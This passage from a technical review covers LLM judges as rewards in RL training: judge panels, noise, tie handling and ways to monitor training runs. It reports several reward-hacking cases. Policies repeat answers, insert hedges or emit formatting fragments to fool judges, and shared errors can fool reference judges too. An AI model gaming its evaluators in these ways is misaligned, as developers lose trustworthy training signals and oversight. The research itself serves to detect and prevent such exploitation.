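| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The first five of the panel's nine judges provided 90% of its effective votes on MNLI. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies didn't remove the correlation between them, as the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

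The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to panels, since a developer needs reference answers to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Some of the correlation on the first three tests may come from ambiguous items, where the models share a defensible reading that most people rejected. That seems less likely to explain the result on RewardBench, which has more clear-cut answers and showed the highest correlation.

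Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern among judges of computer-using agents. A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, at several times the cost. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of cases, but this is weak evidence that a cleverer way of combining verdicts could do much better. With yes-or-no verdicts, a judge that accepts everything and one that rejects everything would together score 100% on this measure, and the pool contained both very lenient and rather strict judges.

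### Early training experiments

Researchers first trained against panels of reward models, which score responses without writing verdicts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarizes the main studies. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) and Coste and colleagues (2024) found that panels often reduced exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that panels worked better when their members differed before fine-tuning, and that policies could still exploit failures common to all members.

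Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, had language models rank pairs of situations in grid worlds and robot simulations, and trained a scoring model on the rankings. The agent's reward was the change in score from one situation to the next. If the language model prefers one situation in a share $c$ of repeated calls, the best-fitting difference in score for that pair is $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. This difference is 2.2 when $c$ is 90% and zero when the calls split evenly, so inconsistent rankings produce little reward.

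In one test where only 60% of the rankings were correct, using ten rankings per pair instead of one raised the agent's average return from zero to nearly the best possible. But those errors were random by design, so repetition was certain to average them out. Five rankings per pair from a real model, Mixtral, also improved learning in all four tasks tested.

### A panel that the policy learned to fool

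In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), a panel of language models failed to stop exploitation. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the GSM8K mathematics problems by asking an evaluator model whether each answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". Reading this probability directly instead of sampling a verdict removes nearly all judge noise, much as averaging a very large number of calls would.

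At first the policy served as its own evaluator, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued far beyond that, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer many times, or to insist that no other conclusion was logical. The update didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so neither that division nor judge noise can explain the drop in accuracy.

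Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed as the reward rose.

Averaging log-probabilities gives a dissenting evaluator extra weight. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the average log-probability corresponds to 31%, whereas the ordinary average is 75%. The policy nevertheless found wrong solutions that most of the evaluators endorsed. These evaluators were small, and accuracy had also declined late in training when SmolLM3 was the only evaluator. The policy might have taken longer to exploit a stronger panel.

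### When a panel produced a better policy

Panels did better in *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), but only with changes to how the reward used the judges' scores. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, using either one of five judges or a pair of judges. For pairs, they tried the plain mean of the two ratings and two refinements.

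The first weights judges by confidence. It uses the probabilities that a judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5 to compute the expected rating and the variance $v$ of the ratings, then gives the judge a weight of $1/(1+v)$. If one judge puts all its probability on 4 and the other splits it evenly between 1 and 5, their expected ratings are 4 and 3 and their weights are 1 and 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83, compared with a plain mean of 3.5.

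The second refinement drops responses on which the judges disagree strongly. In the medical runs, if two ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale, the response gets the average reward of the remaining responses in its group, which makes its advantage zero. The table shows scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
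| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain mean, disagreements dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

The plain mean scored between its two judges, as expected if averaging only diluted the better judge's ratings. The combination of both refinements beat every individual judge. Since an expected rating contains no sampling noise, part of the rise from 0.295 to 0.364 could come from removing that noise. But the same change introduced the confidence weights and a coarser rating scale, so the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

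The medical gains may be partly due to luck. On a subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no responses dropped, 0.273 with 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. Such large swings after small changes suggest that scores vary between runs by about as much as the gains Liu and colleagues report. They also chose the 30% threshold using these benchmark prompts. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the benchmark's grader, but the best method still ranked first when a model from another family regraded the responses. On graduate-level science questions with known answers, the best pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that wasn't statistically significant across five runs.

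### What agreement between judges can't show

Dropping disagreements removes only errors that the judges don't share. To see why, split each judge's error into a common part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$, all independent of one another. Afrin and Shihab show that the average error of $n$ judges and the average squared spread of their scores around the panel mean are then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

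The disagreement $D$ doesn't depend on the common error. If four judges have individual errors with a variance of 1, their disagreement averages 0.75 whether or not they also share an error. But the variance of the panel's average error is 0.25 without a common error and 1.25 with a common error of variance 1.

Without outside evidence, even sophisticated statistics can't correct an error that every judge shares. If every judge adds two undeserved points for a bulleted summary, the panel's scores are exactly what they would be if the judges were accurate and such summaries deserved the points. A policy that learns to write bulleted summaries may even earn more consistent scores from the panel.

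A single stronger judge provides outside evidence, but its own mistakes distort the estimate. If this reference judge scores a response one point too low, every training judge appears to have scored it one point too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent errors in the reference look like an error common to the whole panel. Two references with independent errors would correct for this, but language models' errors are unlikely to be independent. In their tests on open-ended prompts, the rankings from two reference models were negatively correlated, at −0.21.

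They also analyze how a search for high scores exploits the remaining error. Suppose a system writes $K$ responses and keeps the one the panel scores highest. If the panel's average error is normally distributed with variance $v$, the expected amount by which the panel overrates the chosen response is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, apart from any offset common to all the responses. A panel equivalent to two independent judges halves $v$ relative to a single judge, but increasing the number of responses from 4 to 16 doubles $\ln K$ and returns the limit to its value for one judge and 4 responses.

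In a test on 120 GSM8K problems, selecting from 32 candidate answers by the average score of five models gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. This was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average for single models, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The panel's scores for the selected answers were also less inflated. The small model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of the problems, and the test involved no policy training, so it shows at most that panels can improve selection somewhat.

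### Where extra computing power helps most

A developer who can afford more computation could call the judge again, sample more responses or use more prompts. A simple model shows when repeated calls are worth their price. Suppose a training step uses $N$ responses and calls the judge $k$ times on each. Let $s$ be the spread of the stable part of the scores within a group and $t$ the standard deviation of the noise. The variance of the random part of the update is then roughly proportional to $(s^2+t^2/k)/N$. If writing a response and training on it costs $C$ and a judge call costs $c$, the step costs $N(C+kc)$. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

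$$k = \frac{t}{s}\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}}$$

With $s = 0.05$ and $t = 0.10$, two judge calls per response are best if a call costs as much as a response. Reaching the same precision would take an 11% larger budget with one call and a 50% larger budget with eight. If responses are long and cost nine times as much as a judge call, six calls are best. If a judge call costs four times as much as a response, one call is best, and the rest of the budget should go to more responses.

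In the model, responses to new prompts and extra responses to the same prompt are equally useful. New prompts also average out differences between prompts, while larger groups of responses to the same prompt are less likely to give no training signal. There is little direct evidence on noisy judges. In *REAL* (2026), raising the number of responses per prompt from 4 to 16 improved the trained model's correlation with reference scores from 0.637 to 0.679, but the trained model was itself a judge being trained to grade.

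Repeated calls also reduce noise more if the noisiest responses get more of them. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes dividing a fixed number of calls according to the variance of each response's scores, to minimize the largest error. For training, the total noise in a group of responses matters more than the largest error. Suppose two responses have noise standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, and the developer can make 20 calls. With ten calls each, the variances of the two average scores add up to 0.25. Giving the noisier response 18 calls and the other 2 makes the two errors equal, but the total is still 0.25. Dividing the calls in proportion to the standard deviations, 15 and 5, lowers the total to 0.20.

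None of this helps if the judge's main errors are consistent. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 69.7% of the hard cases and cost about $100 to judge the full set of 1,019 runs. The best judge costing under $3 was right on 57.0% of the hard cases. A developer could run that judge more than 30 times for the price of Opus, but repetition would correct only the errors that vary from call to call. On RewardBench 2, however, Lail and Markham found that averaging eight calls to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini was more accurate than a single call to GPT-5.4 (79.2% versus 71.7%), at 1.2 times the cost. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what to look for raised the smaller model's accuracy to 81.5% at almost no extra cost.

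But a more accurate or consistent judge doesn't guarantee a better policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models with GRPO while varying how the judge reported its verdicts. The judges' verdicts were most consistent across repeated calls when they gave no explanation, but this format produced the best policy in only 3 of 16 comparisons. Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 agreed with stronger models' verdicts less often than true-or-false answers did, yet they led to better policies in 7 of 8 comparisons. Many of the differences between policies were no larger than the variation between runs.

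Giving the evaluator a few known answers may help more than collecting more verdicts. Rentschler and Roberts showed their evaluator the correct answer on a fraction of the training problems. With answers on 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable during extended training, and with answers on 1% it declined only slightly. Their problems had short numerical answers that the evaluator could compare directly. For medical advice or creative writing, a developer would need trusted human grades or model responses instead, and the experiment doesn't show how many would be enough.

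## Whether small score differences carry information

When one response averages 7.3 over many calls to a judge and another averages 7.1, a developer must decide whether to reward them differently. Some researchers want judges to separate responses more finely, because a group with equal rewards produces no update and its data is wasted. Others want more ties, because if one of two equally good responses gets a slightly higher reward, the policy will learn whatever feature raised it.

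### Ties and false differences

*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes how yes-or-no rewards leave many groups of responses tied, while the graded scores of reward models have no fixed limits and can make the advantages unstable. Its remedy is to use the responses' ranking within each group.

Other methods also replace separate scores with rankings. *RankBuffer* (2026) notes that separately assigned scores often cluster or tie, so it ranks the whole group and turns each position into a reward. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the judge repeatedly compares responses to the same prompt, and the results become the rewards. It beat the other reward designs the paper tested on Deep Research Bench, but it doesn't remove the judge's own errors.

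A complete ranking has no ties, even when every response is equally good. If a judge ranks eight equally good responses, GRPO gives the top one an advantage of +1.53 and the bottom one −1.53. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, warns that a wrong order misleads the policy. Graded scores can have a similar effect because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which can enlarge tiny differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) leaves out the division for this reason.

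Forcing an update from a tied group doesn't necessarily help either. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes the effect of adding artificial responses with a reward of 0 to a group of correct ones. With eight correct responses, adding one artificial response gives each correct one an advantage of 0.35, and adding eight raises it to 1. But the paper reports that larger advantages don't lead to better performance. All eight correct responses get the same advantage, so the policy doesn't learn which of them is best.

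### Measuring false differences

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, make the case for more ties. They argue that most tests of reward models check only whether a better response gets a higher score, and ignore whether equally good responses get equal scores. They measure the two separately. For responses $a$ and $b$ with scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, true qualities $u(a)$ and $u(b)$, and a tolerance $\epsilon$ below which a difference counts as a tie,

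$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b)+\epsilon \mid u(a)>u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a)-r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a)=u(b)\big)$$

One prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, so the two correct answers differed more from each other than either of them did from the incorrect one.

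A reward model can score every good response above every bad one and still have no specificity, which is the ability to treat equally good responses as tied. Suppose good responses deserve 1 and bad ones 0, and the model adds an error drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. Two good responses then almost never get exactly the same score. Counting scores within a set tolerance of each other as ties raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability, the ability to tell good responses from bad. The average of the two measures peaks at 83%, with a tolerance of two-thirds, where discriminative ability is 78% and specificity is 89%. Replacing every score above 0.5 with 1 and every other score with 0 brings both measures to 100%. The proof that this rounding works requires errors smaller than half the difference in quality. With larger errors, rounding can turn a small mistake into a large one.

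These errors are small but consistent, unlike random judge noise. Viswanathan and colleagues treat them as a stable function of the response, which a policy can learn.

### From random passes to clusters

Their remedy is to group similar scores and give every response in a cluster the same reward. They first estimate how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times with a random 2% of its units switched off. If two scores differ by $d$ and have estimated standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, the probability that the underlying difference is smaller than a chosen limit $\Delta$ is

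$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-d}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-d}{s}\right), \qquad s=\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two responses can share a cluster only if this probability exceeds a second setting, $p^*$, and every pair in the cluster must meet the condition. The clusters then get whole-number rewards in order of their average score.

For Skywork V1, two responses can share a cluster if the probability that their scores are within $\Delta = 10$ of each other is at least $p^* = 0.8$. If both scores have a standard deviation of 3 and their means differ by 5, that probability is 88%, so the responses can share a cluster. If the means differ by 8, it is 68%, so they can't.

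The method therefore uses randomness to measure uncertainty, then removes the randomness from the reward, apart from any effect on which responses share a cluster. ReDit instead adds random numbers to the reward to break ties.

Surprisingly, the formula makes a merger less likely when the scores are more uncertain. If both standard deviations are 10, even two identical scores have only a 52% probability of a true difference below 10, so the method keeps them separate. It merges two responses only when there is enough evidence that they are equal. The limit $\Delta$ may therefore affect mergers more than the uncertainty estimate does, which would fit the finding that using anywhere from 3 to 12 random passes made almost no difference. Viswanathan and colleagues chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ using 13 handwritten prompts with labeled sets of equally good answers.

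The table shows how clustering affected four reward models on prompts that have several correct answers.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before → after | Specificity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

Averaging the four random passes without clustering didn't improve specificity for any of the models. Clustering did, but it also merged some correct answers with incorrect ones. GRM scored every correct answer above every incorrect one on 83.3% of prompts before clustering, but on only 35.3% afterwards.

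### Training on clustered scores

Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw to test whether false differences harm training. Most of the training pairs, 80% or 90%, taught the models to prefer responses that followed instructions correctly. In the rest, both responses were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the preferred one contained hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

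With 20% hedging pairs, policies trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as they filled their responses with hedges. One policy answered a riddle with "a casino" early on, but later inserted "possibly" in places where it made no sense. Policies trained on clustered scores hedged less and kept their accuracy. Limiting extreme scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%, so clustering did more than limit extreme scores. Each result averages three runs.

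This is good evidence that small consistent preferences can add up to serious exploitation. Clustering can stop this only while the bonus is too small to move a response into a higher cluster. A policy could still exploit the judge by finding a larger bonus or combining several small ones.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on ordinary prompts, using the four existing reward models, two KL penalties and three runs per setting. Across three benchmarks, this gave 24 comparisons between clustered and raw scores. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 and never significantly worse. The lack of significant losses partly reflects how much the runs varied. With Skywork V2 and the higher KL penalty, clustering lowered average accuracy on MATH from 51.6% to 33.4%, but one of the three runs had answered example questions from the prompt instead of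 the actual question, which made the spread too wide for the drop to count as significant. All the experiments used one policy model and reward models that output a number, so they are only indirectly relevant to judges that write verdicts. Viswanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that clustering can slow learning, which is what supporters of finer scores worry about.

### Do fewer ties produce better policies?

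Zhang and colleagues, who varied how a judge reports its verdicts, also measured the tie rate, the average share of response pairs in a group with identical rewards. If six of eight responses score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 54%. They counted silent groups too, in which all eight rewards are equal.

Replacing true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10 lowered the tie rate in all eight settings. But ratings had an advantage in training only with the stronger judge. With the weaker judge, they produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. If ties were the main problem, policies trained with the weaker judge should have benefited too.

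Ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings, which may also explain the better policies. However, the measure of repeatability favors ratings. A verdict that flips from true to false counts as complete disagreement, while a rating that moves from 7 to 6 counts as 90% agreement.

Two other changes to the judge's instructions raised the tie rate sharply for the same policy, Qwen3-1.7B. In medicine, the judge stopped giving explanations. In science, a different judge assessed all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time.

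| Change | Tied pairs | Silent groups | Policy's scores on two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (medicine) | 34.8% → 69.4% | 6.2% → 38.8% | 0.261 → 0.262; 0.321 → 0.323 |
| All criteria at once (science) | 26.3% → 63.6% | 2.6% → 33.8% | 0.558 → 0.547; 0.516 → 0.494 |

In medicine, the policy did just as well even though more than a third of the groups gave it no training signal. In science it did slightly worse, but ties may not be the cause, because assessing all the criteria together also usually made judges less accurate. These results suggest that a policy can learn well despite many ties as long as the remaining groups contain useful comparisons, though the tie counts cover only the first 80 steps of one run per setting.

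### An accurate judge with almost constant scores

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against relying on nearly equal scores. Most of its judges are probes, which read a language model's internal activations and calculate the probability that a response meets a criterion. A probe doesn't write a verdict, so sampling adds no noise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science rubrics with different judges and had GPT-4o grade the resulting policies.

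| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses (macro-F1) | Spread of rewards within groups | Average reward late in training | Policy's score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.032 | 0.911 | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.0005 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| 8B judge that writes verdicts | 0.609 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.594 |

The 8B probe agreed with GPT-4o more often than the 1.7B probe did, yet it trained a much worse policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe's almost constant rewards gave GRPO too little variation to learn from. But GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which would have turned differences of 0.0005 into full-sized advantages. If the training used this division, the policy was still receiving large updates, possibly based on meaningless differences, and the result supports treating such small differences as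 ties.

The rewards may also have become constant because the policy exploited the probe. By the end of training, the 8B probe gave nearly every response a perfect score, while GPT-4o rated the policy at 0.506. One response that GPT-4o scored at zero contained repeated fragments of chat formatting. If the policy had learned to write responses that the probe always accepted, the differences in reward would have disappeared for the same reason as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, where policies learned to include a trigger word. Xie and colleagues measured the spread of rewards only at the end of training, on eight groups per judge, so we can't tell from their data whether it shrank before or after the policy went wrong.

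A wider spread didn't guarantee a better policy either. The judge that wrote verdicts had the widest spread but trained a weaker policy than the 1.7B probe. That difference could be luck, since each policy comes from one run and the test used only 100 prompts.

### Judges that reason before answering

Judges that write out their reasons seem well suited to finding small differences in quality. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested this for creative writing with Qwen3 judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, and others answered immediately. A 32-billion-parameter reference judge, which had learned from votes on Reddit stories, provided the correct answers and rated the trained policies.

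The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of stories. But training with the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The best ratings of policies trained with those judges averaged 126 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and a policy of the same size, the judge's rating of the policy kept rising between steps 320 and 460 while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. A version of the same judge that chose correctly 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that chose correctly 82.3% of the time.

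Random variation in the reasoning could explain these results, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training. The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning with GRPO, while the others learned directly from examples of correct verdicts. Raychev and colleagues also didn't measure how often either kind changed its verdict on repeated calls during training.

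Their training method also removes some of the noise. It uses online DPO, in which the policy writes two responses and learns to make the preferred one more likely. The judge compares the responses in both orders, and the software drops the pair if the verdicts conflict. If a judge randomly picks the worse response 30% of the time in each order, independently, this rule drops 42% of pairs and lowers the error rate among the rest to 16%. Online DPO also doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, so the results are weak evidence of how GRPO would respond to the same judges.

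The advantage of judges that answer immediately may not be real. The reference judge also answers immediately and belongs to the same model family, so it may share their preferences. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies and preferred the policies trained with immediate answers in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with immediate answers began with the same line, which few readers would consider a sign of good creative writing.

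The researchers tested majority votes of 5 and 16 verdicts from the reasoning judges only on the fixed stories, where accuracy improved modestly. They did not try these votes as a training reward.

### A test that a developer can run

A developer can check whether a judge reliably distinguishes two particular responses by scoring each one several times and keeping the difference only if it exceeds what repeated calls would produce by chance. If repeated scores of one response have a standard deviation of $t$, and each response gets $k$ calls, a simple rule is to keep the difference between two average scores only if

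$$|\bar s_i-\bar s_j| > 2t\sqrt{2/k}$$

If a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a 10-point scale and each average comes from four calls, the cutoff for treating two averages as different is 0.85. Averages of 7.3 and 7.1 would count as a tie, while 8.3 and 7.1 would not. Averaging sixteen calls would lower the cutoff to 0.42.

The rule works for one pair but is too lenient for a whole group. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so about half of groups will contain a difference above 0.85 even when all eight responses are equally good. To limit these false alarms to 5% of groups, the gap between the highest and lowest average must exceed about 1.3. A developer could skip groups that fail this stricter test and leave the scores in the others unchanged. This avoids having to handle averages such as 7.0, 7.6 and 8.2, where, under the pairwise rule, the middle response ties with both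 of the others but they don't tie with each other.

Skipping groups also discards real information. Suppose one response deserves 0.3 points more than another and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. With one judge call per response, the better response scores higher 64% of the time. That is weak evidence about one pair, but it favors better responses over thousands of prompts. Even with four calls per response, the two-response rule would treat the pair as tied about 90% of the time. Small differences are therefore worth keeping if they reflect quality on average, especially in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If they instead reflect a consistent preference for hedging, keeping them will reinforce hedging just as steadily.

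A developer can't distinguish these cases from repeated calls alone, and also needs some prompts with several answers known to be equally good, like the 13 that Viswanathan and colleagues wrote. If a judge's average scores for those answers differ by more than the spread across repeated calls can explain, the judge is rewarding something other than quality. The features that the higher-scoring answers share may show what a policy would learn to exploit.

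## Whether noise hides exploitation from the people watching

Developers usually track a training run by the judge's average score on a fixed set of prompts. Averaging cancels most judge noise, so noise hides an exploit mainly while the exploit is rare. Misreading the average is a bigger danger, because it can rise either when responses improve or when the model exploits the judge more.

### What an average score can show

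Suppose a developer scores two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy from different points in training, on 1,000 prompts each. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$0.3\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{1000}} = 0.013$$

A drift of 0.03 stands out because it is more than two standard errors, a difference that chance rarely produces. An exploit that appears in 1% of responses and adds 0.5 to the score of each moves the average by only 0.005, which is too little to stand out. The developer would need about 29,000 prompts to detect it, unless it spread to more than 5% of responses.

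Most of that 0.3 probably comes from differences in prompt difficulty and from the policy writing a different response each time, rather than from judge noise. Suppose the variance of 0.09 consists of 0.06 from differences between prompts, 0.02 from the policy and 0.01 from the judge. A judge with no noise would lower the standard error only from 0.0134 to 0.0126. Giving both checkpoints the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt would lower it to 0.0077, because the differences between prompts cancel. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends such paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers cuts this to between 2 and 4 points.

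Judge noise matters more when the developer searches for individual exploits. In the paired example, the change in score on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.245. If the changes are normally distributed, chance alone raises the score by more than 0.5 on about 20 of the 1,000 prompts. Scores for about half of the ten responses with the exploit will rise that much too. A developer who reads the 25 responses with the largest increases would find about five exploits, while a random 25 would usually contain none. With eight judge calls per response, the developer would need to read only 13 responses to find those five. Wang and colleagues, who added known biases to a judge, also built an automated audit that searches training responses for signs of exploitation.

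If observers miss an exploit while it is rare, they often find it later, because successful exploits spread. Lyu and colleagues counted exploitation as starting when a pattern's share of wrong but accepted test responses had risen by 5 percentage points and stayed there at the next check. By then the judge had rewarded the pattern 234 to 804 times. An exploit that works on only one unusual kind of prompt could stay below such a threshold for the whole run.

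### Mistaking a consistent error for noise

A developer can also see an exploit and dismiss it as noise, because they expect a noisy judge to give some wrong verdicts and exploits can look like ordinary mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math with judges that didn't see the correct answers. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

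Sampling did not cause that verdict, although it looks like a chance error on its own. The reward came from the probabilities the judge assigned to "Yes" and "No", so a second call would have given nearly the same result. In the runs that paired the smallest policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate on 200 test problems rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

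Developers can distinguish a chance error from a consistent one by calling the judge repeatedly on the same response. Suppose a judge accepts ordinary bad responses 20% of the time by chance and accepts an exploit 90% of the time. A developer finds a bad response that the judge accepted and calls the judge ten more times on it. An exploit will get at least eight acceptances 93% of the time, while an ordinary bad response will do so about once in 13,000 cases. The original acceptance shouldn't count, because the developer chose the response on that basis.

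This test works only if the developer already knows the response is bad, since a judge also accepts good responses steadily. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that a judge's reliability and its validity (whether it measures the right thing) place no bound on each other.

### Comparing two judges

Few developers can check thousands of responses by hand, so some compare the training judge's scores with those of a reference judge. Scores that move in opposite directions, as they did in the runs by Yang and colleagues, are a warning sign of exploitation. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

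The algebra is simplest for yes-or-no verdicts. If a share $\theta$ of responses is good, a judge with fixed error rates accepts a share $\mathrm{FP}+J\theta$ of them. Marking the reference judge's values with a prime, the gap between the two acceptance rates is

$$(\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FP}') + (J-J')\,\theta$$

Random errors at a fixed rate can change this gap slightly. If J is 0.7 for the training judge and 0.9 for the reference judge, and the share of good responses, $\theta$, falls by 0.2, the gap widens by 0.04. But both acceptance rates fall in that case, because both rise and fall with $\theta$. One can rise while the other falls only if at least one judge's error rates have changed.

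In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked the disagreement criterion by criterion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics and used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

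| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On HealthBench, a separate benchmark, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

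Noise can make the undeserved share of new credits rise without any exploitation. Suppose that between any two checks, chance gives the policy nine new credits it doesn't deserve. If the policy also learns to meet nine more criteria, half of the new credits are undeserved. If learning later slows to three criteria, the undeserved share rises to 75%, although the judge is no noisier. The figures for GPT-4o-mini may therefore overstate how fast exploitation grew. But constant noise can't explain why GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off.

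Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy write responses $y$ with the rubric $C$ in its instructions, then compared the probability it gave those responses with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of }\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x, C)\big]$$

The average is per token. A value near zero means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in view. In all four runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no signal to stop.

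A reference judge that uses the training rubric can miss problems that the rubric doesn't mention. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's responses had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

### When the reference judge is fooled too

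If both judges' scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may be exploiting an error that the judges share. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of such a shared error.

Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scored responses to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the trained judges gave a score immediately. Others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the reference judge. Each trained judge then supplied the reward for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 other prompts.

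With the judges that scored immediately, most policies reached the training judge's maximum score of 9 while the reference judge's score fell, which exposed the exploitation. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. The reference judge's score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster.

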